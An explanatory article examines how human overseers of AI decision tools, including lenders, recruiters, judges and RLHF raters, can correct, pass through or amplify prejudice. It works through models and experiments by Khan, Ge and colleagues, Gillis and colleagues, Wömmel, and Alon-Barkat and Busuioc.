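# When AI systems amplify the prejudices of the humans overseeing them

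## What are human overseers meant to do, and where can their prejudices enter?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor, check or overrule what an automated system does. A bank employee looks at a credit model's recommendation before the bank refuses a loan. A judge sees a risk score before setting bail, a doctor reads a scan alongside a program's diagnosis, and a recruiter works through a ranked list of candidates. At an earlier stage, paid workers compare pairs of chatbot answers and mark the better one, and developers train the chatbot on those marks. All these people are overseers because their judgment determines whether an AI output takes effect or what kind of output the system produces later.

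Both arrangements are usually called "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term for any design in which people give feedback, validate outputs, make decisions or label data. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to such broad use. They advise readers to ask whether the human acts during training or at the decision, because feedback that improves a model doesn't check the case being decided. That distinction is useful for judging sales claims, but prejudice can enter at either stage.

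People had good reasons to expect oversight to help. Suppose a credit model recommends refusing a mortgage because the applicant missed three payments last spring. The lender opens the file and finds that the applicant was in hospital during those months, which the model has no input for. Or suppose a surgeon's income is entered as $30,000 a year because somebody dropped a zero. The software processes that figure like any other, but a person who has seen the payslip can correct it. And if a bad refusal still goes out, the applicant has somebody to hold to account. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), which collects these arguments from the legal and technical literature, points out that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be liable for anything. A lender who signs the decision can be liable, and knows this beforehand. The EU's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires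 that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, rests partly on the same hopes.

According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically either domain experts who can judge whether an output is accurate or specialists trained to spot AI failures. An experienced lender, for example, knows things about lending that no credit model contains.

But the discretion that lets a lender make allowances for a hospital stay also lets the lender reject an applicant over a surname. Corrêa and colleagues also note that overseers may lack the time, training or formal authority to overrule the machine. The standard example of how little human involvement guarantees is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials working with a risk-scoring model wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

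### One loan application

Prejudice can enter a loan decision at more than one point, including before any algorithm runs. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes the path of an American mortgage application.

When a borrower first inquires about a loan, a loan officer or an online form quickly checks their credit score and reported income, and people who look unlikely to qualify may be told there is little point in continuing. A prejudiced officer could discourage a minority applicant at this stage without leaving a refusal on record. Loan officers then help borrowers find the right pay stubs and tax returns, and if an officer helps some people less, more of their files will be incomplete. Bhutta and colleagues found no clear evidence of the discouragement, but they did find that lenders often attributed otherwise unexplained minority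 denials to "verification" or "incomplete application", which might reflect unequal help.

The automated underwriting system is used only after this. It is a program that applies a government-backed mortgage institution's lending guidelines to the applicant's credit score, debts and other details, and returns a recommendation. Although race and neighbourhood are not among its inputs, minority applicants still receive fewer favourable recommendations, largely because they have lower credit scores and more debt relative to their means. Bhutta and colleagues trace those differences at least in part to discrimination elsewhere, for instance in the labour market, and the effects of that discrimination remain in the credit file even when race is not an input.

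Finally, the lender decides, which is the step people usually mean by oversight. The lender can accept the recommendation or override it by deciding differently. Lenders do override recommendations, often by imposing stricter credit standards of their own. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) works through the possible combinations for a hypothetical credit model that flags its own uncertain predictions. When the model recommends refusal and the lender approves, the lender may have supplied missing context, as the designers of oversight hoped. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about the reverse case, in which the model recommends approval and the lender refuses. The lender may know something the data omit, may simply be prejudiced, or may distrust any prediction flagged as uncertain, and a log of overrides shows the same entry in all three cases.

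How the lender uses the recommendation matters as much as what the lender believes about the applicant. A lender with automation bias follows the model's advice despite evidence against it, and so lets its errors through, whether or not they are unfair. A lender with algorithm aversion discounts advice because it comes from a machine, and falls back on personal judgment, including any prejudice in it. A lender who shows selective adherence follows advice more often when it fits a stereotype about the applicant, so, unlike in the other two cases, the applicant's group itself changes how much weight the lender gives the advice.

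Counting how often people agree with advice can overstate how much they follow it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw the bail recommendation of a risk-scoring formula based on age and criminal history. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70 percent of cases when it was hidden. Showing it raised that figure by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

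### One chatbot answer

Suppose the refused applicant then asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot could explain how to demand the reasons in writing and contest any errors, or it could suggest saving for a few years and trying again. Both answers are polite, and neither is false. Which one the chatbot tends to give depends partly on how people judged similar answers months earlier, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

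*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions more readily. Raters, the people paid to label data or compare outputs, first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model was the base policy, meaning the model before preference training. The raters then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. These rankings are the preference data, and they covered about 33,000 prompts.

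From those records the developers trained a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a prediction of how much raters would like it. Only differences between the numbers matter. If answer A scores $r_A$ and answer B scores $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two gives 88. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training pushes the chatbot towards high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the base policy. This step used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) says that once the reward model has learned the patterns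 in raters' preferences, it can automate their decisions.

If raters prefer the fighting answer when the user's name sounds white and the patient one when it does not, the reward model has to predict that difference to predict their choices well. The training formula is the same for a stereotype as for a preference for short sentences.

A rater's prejudice can enter most obviously when they compare outputs, but the researchers' views enter too. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and chose the raters partly by how far they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. They selected about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, so a second person would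 seldom have checked a prejudiced choice. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that contractors' beliefs, identity and cultural background may affect their judgments. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), had already argued that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect. In a voluntary survey answered by 21 of that paper's own raters, respondents were more likely to be White and American.

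Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this applies to the chatbots of late 2026. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in September 2026, reports that AI systems now supply part of the preference data and that nobody outside the companies knows the proportions for the latest models. Leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive asset, though. Lambert also leaves open whether professional raters follow their instructions or their "innate values", which is central to whether their prejudices enter the data.

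A lender's prejudice affects the applicants that lender reviews, but a rater's prejudice can spread much further. The rater never meets the people affected, and if the reward model learns the prejudice from the ratings, it can affect every user who asks a similar question.

### Three measurements

To tell whether an overseer has made decisions fairer, one needs to know the disparity in decisions made by the human alone, by the AI alone, and by the two together. The disparity is the difference in outcomes, in percentage points, between groups with the same relevant qualifications.

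In 2018 and 2019, American lenders denied about 18 percent of Black mortgage applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. After Bhutta and colleagues accounted for the automated recommendation, credit score, debts and other risk factors, a gap of about 2 percentage points remained. They argue that even this overstates unequal treatment, because lenders could see risk factors that the researchers could not. The raw gap matters for other reasons, but it cannot show what the overseer did.

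In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 majority and 1,000 minority applicants, all assumed to be equally creditworthy. The lender working alone approves 800 majority and 740 minority applicants, a disparity of 6 percentage points. The AI alone would approve 800 and 760, a disparity of 4 points. The lender then sees the AI's recommendations and makes the final decisions. To keep the arithmetic simple, majority approvals stay at 800 throughout.

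| What the lender does with the recommendations | Minority approvals | Joint disparity | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 20 minority applicants whom the AI would refuse | 780 | 2 | Correction |
| Follows every recommendation | 760 | 4 | Looks like adoption |
| Refuses 20 minority applicants whom the AI would approve | 740 | 6 | Looks like pass-through |
| Refuses 50 minority applicants whom the AI would approve | 710 | 9 | Amplification |

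Correction means the joint disparity is smaller than the AI's alone. Adoption means the overseer has taken on a disparity that came from the AI. Pass-through means the overseer's own disparity has survived, although the AI did not share it. Amplification means their joint decisions are more unequal than either's would be separately. Here, 50 overrides among 2,000 decisions are enough to produce amplification.

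Two rows use only "looks like" because different behavior can produce the same total. A lender could also happen to reach 4 by overriding the AI in both directions. A result of 6 is more ambiguous, because the lender may have ignored the tool or may have adopted the AI's 4 points and added 2. The clean test of pass-through uses an AI with a disparity of 0, which approves 800 from each group. If the lender still ends up at 6, the whole gap came from the lender. A joint disparity of 3 would mean that half of the lender's usual gap had survived.

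Some results have no name, such as a joint disparity of 5, which is better than the lender alone (6) but worse than the AI alone (4). Whether that is an improvement for the bank depends on which of the two it would otherwise have used. Leaving out one of the measurements can therefore mislead. If the lender and AI together score 4, someone who compares that only with the lender's 6 will report that human and machine make a fairer team, even though the AI would also have scored 4 without oversight.

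Researchers already make the same three-way comparison for accuracy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses "complementarity" only for cases where people with AI assistance outperform both people alone and AI alone, and Ben-Michael and colleagues designed their method around the same comparison. Randomising whether the judge sees the AI's recommendation gives results for judges with and without AI, and the researchers can compute the AI's recommendation for every case. They note that fairness also depends on how the human's and the AI's biases interact, but their analysis measures only accuracy. They also face a problem that would arise in any lending study, where nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so outcomes cannot confirm which applicants were equally qualified.

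Few studies measure disparity for humans alone, AI alone, and the two together. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) does so for gender at a Danish job portal, comparing recruiters' own searches, a model that recommends candidates, and the two combined. The combination was the fairest. However, the recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, so the kinds of job involved may account for some of the difference.

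More often, a study lacks one of the comparisons needed. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, an October 2019 digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reported that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6 percent more often than comparable others, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that this line of research did not control for credit scores. In-person lenders also commonly use automated underwriting, so the comparison is probably closer to one between lenders using AI and AI alone than to one between humans and machines. It does not measure the disparity among lenders working without AI.

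## How can a fair and accurate tool make a prejudiced person's decisions more unequal?

A lender with a disparity of 6 points who adopts a tool with a disparity of 0 may end up somewhere in between, but in theory the lender can also end up above 6, or stay at 6 when a differently designed tool would have helped. This is possible because a prediction affects people only when somebody acts on it. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, conclude from this that only a decision system can be fair or unfair, not a prediction model by itself. They add that one company often builds the model while another makes the decisions, so the people who check the predictions for fairness may never see what a lender does with them.

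### More precise predictions

Khan (2023), in *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?*, starts from a lender who is harsher on minority applicants by a fixed amount. Each applicant has a true risk of default between 0 and 1. The risks follow the same distribution in both groups, so the lender has no accurate reason to treat the groups differently. The lender can't see the true risk and relies on a tool's estimate, which equals the true risk plus a random error. The error averages zero for everybody. If the applicant belongs to the minority, the lender adds a penalty to the estimate, and then refuses anyone whose score is above a cutoff:

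$$S = Y + \varepsilon + \mu \cdot 1[\text{minority}], \qquad \text{refuse if } S > \lambda$$

Here $Y$ is the true risk, $\varepsilon$ is the error (normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$), $\mu$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is the cutoff. In this model, switching to AI only makes $\sigma$ smaller. Both the old tool and the new one are unbiased.

Set the cutoff at 0.5 and the penalty at 0.1. A majority applicant then gets the loan if the tool's estimate is no higher than 0.5, and a minority applicant only if it is no higher than 0.4. (Readers who check the paper should know that Khan's Proposition 2 prints the two groups the wrong way round. Propositions 1 and 3 are right.) For two applicants with the same true risk, the gap in their chances is

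$$\Phi\left(\frac{\lambda - Y}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{\lambda - \mu - Y}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $z$.

Suppose one applicant from each group has a true risk of 0.45, and the bank's old tool has a $\sigma$ of 0.2. The majority applicant gets the loan unless the tool overestimates the risk by more than 0.05, which is a quarter of a standard deviation, so the chance of approval is about 60 percent. The minority applicant gets it only if the tool underestimates the risk by at least 0.05, so the chance is about 40 percent. The gap is 20 points. The bank then buys an AI system with a $\sigma$ of 0.05. The 0.05 margin is now a full standard deviation, so the chances are 84 and 16 percent, and the gap is 68 points.

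Under the old tool, the minority applicant had a decent chance of falling below the stricter cutoff through a lucky error. Khan calls this being "saved by randomness". A more precise tool makes lucky errors of that size rarer. It also makes unlucky ones rarer, which is why the majority applicant's chance of refusal drops from 40 to 16 percent. If there were no errors, the lender would refuse every minority applicant with a risk between 0.4 and 0.5 and approve every majority applicant in the same range. Khan proves that for applicants in this range the gap never shrinks as predictions improve, whatever the penalty, the cutoff or the distribution of risks.

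For applicants further from the cutoffs, the AI system narrows the gap instead. At a true risk of 0.30, the old tool gives a majority applicant an 84 percent chance of a loan and a minority applicant a 69 percent chance, a gap of 15 points. The minority applicant's extra refusals all come from cases where the tool wrongly estimates their risk at between 0.4 and 0.5, a range in which the penalty alone causes the refusal. The AI system rarely makes an error that large, so both applicants nearly always get the loan and the gap falls to 2 points.

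| True risk of both applicants | Gap with the old tool ($\sigma$ = 0.2) | Gap with the AI ($\sigma$ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 19 | 48 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 68 |
| 0.50 | 19 | 48 |
| 0.60 | 15 | 2 |

Whether the lender's total disparity rises therefore depends on how the applicants' risks are distributed. Khan simulated several distributions of risk, and putting them into the formula shows roughly how large the changes are. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the rises and falls cancel, and the average gap stays at about 10 points. If risks follow a bell curve centred on 0.5, many applicants are close to the cutoffs, and the average gap rises from 15 to 22 points. With the same bell curve and a much stricter cutoff of 0.25, most applicants are too risky for either group's cutoff, and the average gap falls from 8 to 5 points.

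Khan also tried a lopsided distribution in which most applicants are low-risk, because real credit scores have roughly that shape. With a cutoff of 0.5, the average gap barely changes, from 12 to 12.5, although the outcomes of individual applicants change a great deal. Khan finds that the average gap changes most, in either direction, when the penalty is large, the old tool was noisy and the gain in precision is big.

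Cutoffs can create large gaps without any prejudiced reviewer. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a company that used to hire 51 percent of male applicants and 49 percent of female applicants. It trains a perfectly calibrated model on those records and hires everyone whose predicted chance of being hired is at least 50 percent. The company now hires every man and no women, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100. The scores from the company's model differed slightly between the sexes, whereas in Khan's model the tool's estimates have the same distribution in both groups, so a single cutoff would produce no gap.

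The distinction matters to a bank whose lending decisions have become more unequal since it bought an AI system. If the scores differ between equally creditworthy groups, the bank can retrain the model or change its data. If the lenders' penalty is responsible, retraining won't help, and Khan suggests giving lenders less discretion. Khan worries that people will blame the AI in both cases and give up a tool that predicts well.

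The argument depends on the penalty staying the same after the tool improves. Khan allows the penalty to come from dislike or from a false belief. If a lender simply dislikes lending to minority applicants, better predictions give them no reason to drop the penalty. But a lender who adds 0.1 because they think the tool underestimates minority risk ought to revise that belief if the evidence goes against it. Khan accepts that this could happen eventually, but gives several reasons why it would be slow. Lenders don't know what goes into a commercial model and can't see how large its errors are. They may not notice when the supplier replaces the model, since they still get a number on a screen. They also decide quickly and get little feedback. These reasons are convincing for an unannounced upgrade, but less so for a bank that announces its new AI system and trains everyone to use it.

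An experiment could settle this by giving lenders old loan files with known outcomes and randomly varying the size of the tool's errors. Khan's model predicts that as the errors shrink, the gap will grow for applicants between the two cutoffs and shrink for those far from them, while the distance between the cutoffs stays the same. If lenders relax the stricter cutoff as the predictions improve, the model's central assumption is wrong. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a large case study for the European Commission, examined how people oversee AI-based decision support in lending and hiring.

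### Selective confirmation

Khan's lender uses the tool the same way for everyone and adds the prejudice afterwards. People can also be prejudiced in deciding which recommendations to accept.

Suppose 100 majority and 100 minority applicants apply to a company, all equally suited to the job, and a tool flags 20 from each group for an interview. A recruiter considers only the flagged applicants and interviews 90 percent of those in the majority group and 60 percent of those in the minority group, so 18 majority and 12 minority applicants get interviews. The disparity between the groups is 0 in the tool's flags and 6 percentage points in the joint decisions.

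That still doesn't show that the tool made matters worse, because it leaves out what the recruiter would have done alone. If the recruiter would have interviewed 18 majority and 15 minority applicants, a disparity of 3, then the disparity of 6 is amplification, because it is greater than both the recruiter's 3 and the tool's 0. But if the recruiter would have chosen 18 and 10, the same prejudiced use of the tool would have reduced the disparity from 8 to 6. From the two confirmation rates alone, researchers can detect prejudice in how people use advice, but not amplification.

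A recruiter who would choose 15 minority applicants unaided can end up choosing only 12 after a tool recommends 20. This can happen if 12 of the recruiter's own 15 are also on the tool's list. The recruiter drops the other 3 because the tool didn't recommend them, and rejects 8 people it did recommend. Minority applicants now have to satisfy the tool as well as the recruiter. The recruiter might not think of this as discrimination, because they dropped the 3 applicants on a fair tool's advice.

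Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, ask which tools are safe from this. In their model, the human either follows the tool for a given type of applicant or does what they would have done without it. Types might be levels of education, for example, and the human's choice to follow can depend on both type and group. Ge and colleagues look for tools that cannot increase the human's disparity under any pattern of following, and prove that a tool qualifies exactly when it meets three conditions:

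$$\pi_H(x,0) \le \pi_A(x,0), \qquad \pi_A(x,1) \le \pi_H(x,1), \qquad \alpha(\pi_A) \le \alpha(\pi_H)$$

$\pi_H$ is the chance of a favourable decision from the human alone, and $\pi_A$ is the chance of one from the tool, for an applicant of type $x$ in the disadvantaged group (0) or the advantaged group (1). Ge and colleagues measure the disparity, $\alpha$, among people who deserve the favourable decision. The tool must give every type of disadvantaged applicant at least as high a chance as the human would, and every type of advantaged applicant no higher a chance than the human would. Its disparity must also be no larger than the human's.

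The interview tool breaks these rules twice. It leaves out 3 minority applicants whom the recruiter would have interviewed, and it recommends 20 majority applicants where the recruiter would have interviewed 18. Even if the tool recommended all 15 of the recruiter's minority choices, a recruiter who followed it only for majority applicants would interview 20 majority and 15 minority applicants, a disparity of 5.

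A safer tool would recommend 17 candidates from each group. Its minority list would include all 15 whom the recruiter would have chosen, and its majority list would include only people the recruiter would have chosen. A recruiter who followed it only for the majority would choose 17 majority and 15 minority candidates, and one who followed it only for the minority would choose 18 and 17. No mixture of the tool's recommendations and the recruiter's own choices can raise the disparity above the original 3.

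Ge and colleagues show that it may be impossible to build a tool that is safe in this sense, fair on its own and more accurate than the human. In that case, they would rather give up the tool's own fairness than its safety or its accuracy advantage. They also show that if the human is already perfectly fair, the only safe tool is one that copies the human exactly, which would be useless. The standard is extremely cautious because it guards against ways of following the tool that real recruiters may never show. Ge and colleagues defend it by arguing that nobody can observe how people will follow a tool until they use it, and by then it may have done harm.

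To test selective confirmation, researchers could show recruiters identical files and recommendations and randomly vary the applicant's apparent group. A second set of recruiters would judge the files without the tool. The explanation fails if recruiters confirm recommendations at the same rate for both groups, and the tool isn't amplifying the disparity if the disparity is no larger with it than without it. If the confirmation rates stay at 90 and 60 percent, the gap in interviews should grow in proportion to the number of people flagged. A tool that flags 40 people from each group would then lead to 36 and 24 interviews, a gap of 12. The gap will grow more slowly if recruiters treat the two groups more alike as the list gets longer.

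### Hidden group information

Developers often try to make a tool fair by withholding race or sex from it, and in some fields the law requires this. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) argues that withholding this information can make the final decisions more unequal when the person making them has false beliefs about the groups.

In the model, a person guesses an outcome, such as an exam score, for men and women who are alike in every other way the person can see. The person believes that men outscore women by $\delta$ points. The true difference, $\Delta$, is smaller and may be zero. The person uses one of two simple tools. The blind tool reports the average past score of men and women together. The group-aware tool reports the average for the candidate's sex.

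If the tools made the decisions themselves, the blind one would treat men and women identically and the group-aware one would reproduce the true difference. When a prejudiced person makes the decisions using the tools' reports, the blind tool leads to more unequal decisions than the group-aware one. Suppose the person expects men to score 65 and women 55, when the real averages are 63 and 61. The blind tool reports 62 for everyone. The person concludes that candidates do a little better than expected and raises both guesses, but can still believe that men are 10 points ahead, because a single average gives no evidence about the gap. The group-aware tool reports 63 for a man and 61 for a woman, which is evidence that the gap is only 2 points.

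How much the person learns depends on how much data there is and how sure they were beforehand. After seeing the group-aware averages, the expected gap between the person's guesses is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\delta + \frac{n}{2}\tau^2\Delta}{\sigma^2 + \frac{n}{2}\tau^2}$$

where $n/2$ is the number of past records for each sex, $\sigma$ is the spread of individual scores and $\tau$ is the person's uncertainty about each group's average. With a $\sigma$ of 15 and a $\tau$ of 5, nine records for each sex bring the gap from 10 down to 6, 27 records bring it to 4, and 81 bring it to 2.8. With the blind tool the gap stays at 10 however many records there are.

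In this example the blind tool produces pass-through rather than amplification, because the person's gap is 10 with or without it. When Gillis and colleagues write that leaving out group information "may even increase" disparities, they are comparing the blind tool with the group-aware one. Somebody who deploys a blind tool misses a chance to correct the person, but the example gives no reason to think that the person would have been fairer without it.

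When a tool decides alone and the sexes really do differ, leaving sex out of its inputs makes its decisions more equal but, given enough data, less accurate. In the model, this familiar trade-off disappears when a person who exaggerates the difference makes the decisions and the tool has plenty of data. Including sex then makes the decisions both more equal and more accurate.

This assumes the person wants to be accurate and is willing to learn. If they are certain of their belief, $\tau$ is zero and the formula returns the original 10 points. If they know that women score as well as men but prefer to pick men anyway, better averages won't change their choices. The past scores must also be unbiased, because averages from prejudiced examiners would confirm the prejudice. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge these limits and don't conclude that tools should routinely include race or sex.

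This remedy fails for Khan's lender, whose penalty never changes. Good information therefore has different effects in the two models. It gives Gillis's decision-maker a reason to rely less on a false belief about the group, but it leaves Khan's lender just as prejudiced and removes the errors that used to protect some applicants from that prejudice.

### The experiments on hidden group information

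Gillis and colleagues tested their model in an online experiment. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) registered the experiment in advance and scheduled it for November and December 2022. They recruited 1,241 American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each participant saw up to 12 profiles of people who had taken a six-question maths test in an earlier study, and guessed how well each had done. More accurate guesses earned more money. Each profile gave the test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of other test-takers. This average stood in for the AI, so the experiment tested how people respond to a simple statistic rather than to a machine-learning model.

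The researchers randomly assigned participants to see one of six versions of the average. It covered all test-takers, those in the test-taker's age range, or those with the same age range and education, and each of these either combined men and women or included only the test-taker's gender. The registered plan was for 375 people to see each of the two versions that used age but not education, and for 125 to see each of the other four. Participants made 14,248 guesses in total. Every group saw an average. The closest to an unaided group is the one that saw the overall average for all test-takers, because the researchers had already given everyone that figure at the start.

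Women had done better on the test than men. Participants who saw mixed averages, which favoured neither gender, still guessed on average that men had done better, and this held for all three kinds of mixed average. Among participants who saw gender-specific averages, which favoured women, the difference between guesses for women and men was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The model predicts this reversal, in which averages that favour neither gender lead to more unequal guesses than averages that favour women.

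The details fit the theory less well. Those results use weights that make the profiles resemble the original 396 test-takers, among whom fewer women than men had a four-year degree. Participants actually saw profiles of 12 women and 12 men, matched on age and education. Without the weights, participants who saw mixed averages rated similar men and women about equally, so they did not believe, as the theory requires, that a man will outscore an otherwise similar woman. Gillis and colleagues think that participants misunderstood how education relates to maths performance among women. In a draft from the following March, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023) note that educated women, especially older ones, did particularly well compared with educated men.

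Among the matched profiles, the gender-specific averages raised the guesses for women above those for similar men. This made the guesses more accurate but widened the gap between men and women of the same age and education. That gap is the model's definition of disparity, so including gender increased disparity in this experiment. The supportive result appears only after the weighting.

The registered hypothesis, that gender-specific averages would raise guesses for women relative to guesses for men, was also weaker than the theory. Because the women had done better, anyone who paid attention to the averages would have moved their guesses in that direction, including a participant with no prejudice. The September 2023 version of the paper still labels the experiment "preliminary and incomplete". In the abstract of a June 2025 talk, Gillis (2025) describes a model that now covers preferences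 as well as beliefs, and says the experiment confirms that leaving out protected characteristics can have unintended consequences for fairness. The weighted results support that modest claim, but they don't show that a blind tool preserves a prejudice against women who are otherwise like the men.

A more direct test would measure each participant's beliefs before they see the tool. The model predicts that people who overestimate the difference between groups will still do so after blind advice but will do so less after group-aware advice, and that people who were less sure at the start will change their estimates more. It would count against the model if blind advice alone removed the overestimate, or if people who were open to evidence ignored the group averages.

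In an online hiring experiment reported in *On Human Factors in Machine Fairness* (Wömmel, 2025), participants first estimated how well candidates had done on a maths and science quiz. They then saw predictions from a simple statistical model, revised their estimates and decided whom to hire. Everybody saw the same predictions, but Wömmel told some participants that the model's training data left out gender. Those participants revised their estimates less, and discriminated more when hiring, than participants whose model included gender. Leaving out month of birth, which has no stereotype attached, did not have the same effect.

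Wömmel calls this evidence suggestive. Gillis and colleagues would expect a result in this direction, but their explanation can't account for it, because the blind predictions contained just as much information as the others. Participants seem to have trusted a tool less when they knew that it ignored gender, and to have relied more on their own beliefs. They never hired without an algorithm, so the experiment can't show whether the blind tool made them discriminate more than they would have unaided. Wömmel also found that some participants favoured candidates from certain groups whatever they believed about performance, and neither the predictions nor the removal of gender stopped them. Khan's assumption of a fixed penalty looks most realistic for people like these.

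## Do reviewers follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype?

The recruiter who confirmed 90 percent of a tool's majority candidates and only 60 percent of its minority candidates was hypothetical. Researchers have looked for the same behaviour in real people judging teachers, defendants, job applicants and borrowers. The main alternative explanation to selective adherence is automation bias, which would lead a reviewer to accept the same bad advice about anyone.

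Third, the reviewer may be equally prejudiced with or without advice. The invented figures below show the percentage of applicants that each of three recruiters rejects. All the applicants are clearly suited to the job, but a tool wrongly advises rejecting some of them.

| Recruiter | Majority, no advice | Majority, advised to reject | Minority, no advice | Minority, advised to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
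| Automation bias | 10 | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| Selective adherence | 10 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Fixed prejudice | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |

When the tool advises rejection, selective adherence and fixed prejudice produce the same two rates, 30 and 40 percent. Only decisions made without advice can distinguish them, and several of the best-known experiments don't include such decisions or don't report them.

### Does an algorithm give people permission to discriminate?

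*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that the scores came from a machine-learning algorithm, which was in fact fictitious, and told the others that consultants had produced them. They told everyone that the scores were 95 percent accurate.

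One teacher had a score of only 4, but the worst written evaluation always went to a different teacher. Participants who followed the scores would therefore dismiss the teacher with the 4, while those who trusted the personnel officer would dismiss someone else.

Few people followed the scores. In the first study, a February 2020 survey of 605 members of the public, 11.5 percent followed the score when it came from an algorithm and 11.9 percent when it came from consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count this as evidence against automation bias, which they define as deferring to a machine more than to a human expert. Every participant saw a score, so the study can't show how many would have dismissed the same teacher without one.

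The second study, in March 2020, also tested for prejudice. Some participants saw the teacher with the 4 given a typical Dutch surname, and others saw her named El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. The analysis covered 792 participants of Dutch descent, who dismissed the low-scoring teacher in 12.3 percent of cases when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6 percent when she had a Dutch one.

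That result is fragile. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if the name made no difference, is .04 counting only gaps in the predicted direction and .08 counting gaps in either direction. The researchers had registered their prediction beforehand, which makes the one-sided test defensible, but .04 is only just below the usual threshold of .05. When they left out participants who had misread the task, the figures fell to 9.5 and 7 percent and the difference was no longer significant.

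Splitting the results by the source of the score changes their interpretation more. The table gives the percentage of participants who dismissed the low-scoring teacher, and includes the third study, which tested civil servants.

| Study | Source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan-Dutch name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2020 | Algorithm | 10.6 | 11.6 | +1.0 |
| Public, 2020 | Consultants | 6.2 | 12.9 | +6.7 |
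| Civil servants, 2021 | Algorithm | 5.9 | 2.7 | −3.2 |
| Civil servants, 2021 | Consultants | 10.7 | 7.1 | −3.6 |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc predicted that the gap would be larger when the advice came from an algorithm. They reasoned that an algorithm looks neutral, so it could "give permission" to people who already wanted to discriminate. But among the public, nearly all of the gap appeared when the advice came from human consultants.

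The difference between a gap of 1.0 and one of 6.7 could be chance (p = .15), so the study doesn't show that algorithms restrain prejudice. But it does make a strong licensing effect unlikely. The researchers estimate that the Moroccan name raised the odds of dismissal between 0.19 and 1.27 times as much under algorithmic advice as under human advice. Even at the top of that range, the algorithm would have made the prejudice only modestly worse.

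Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence happens with both human and algorithmic advice. The claim about algorithms is poorly supported, because it rests on the absence of a significant difference between the two kinds of advice, and a study this small could easily miss one. With algorithmic advice, there were about 22 dismissals among the 189 participants who saw the Moroccan name and 23 among the 216 who saw the Dutch one, which is hardly any evidence of selective adherence.

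The Moroccan name also always appeared with the lowest score. Nobody saw Ms El Amrani with a score of 8 or with no score. Someone who wanted to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever her score would therefore look in the data like someone who followed the advice selectively.

A narrower version of the licensing theory could still be true. A consultant's score with a claimed accuracy of 95 percent is also a respectable excuse, so the experiment compared one possible licence with another. The participants also had little need for an excuse, because they were anonymous and never had to defend their choice to a rejected teacher or a manager. A better test would include boards that see no score and would make some participants justify their decisions.

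For the third study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc surveyed 1,345 civil servants in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. These participants were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had the Moroccan name (5.0 percent, compared with 8.3 percent otherwise). They also followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants (4.8 percent compared with 8.6 percent).

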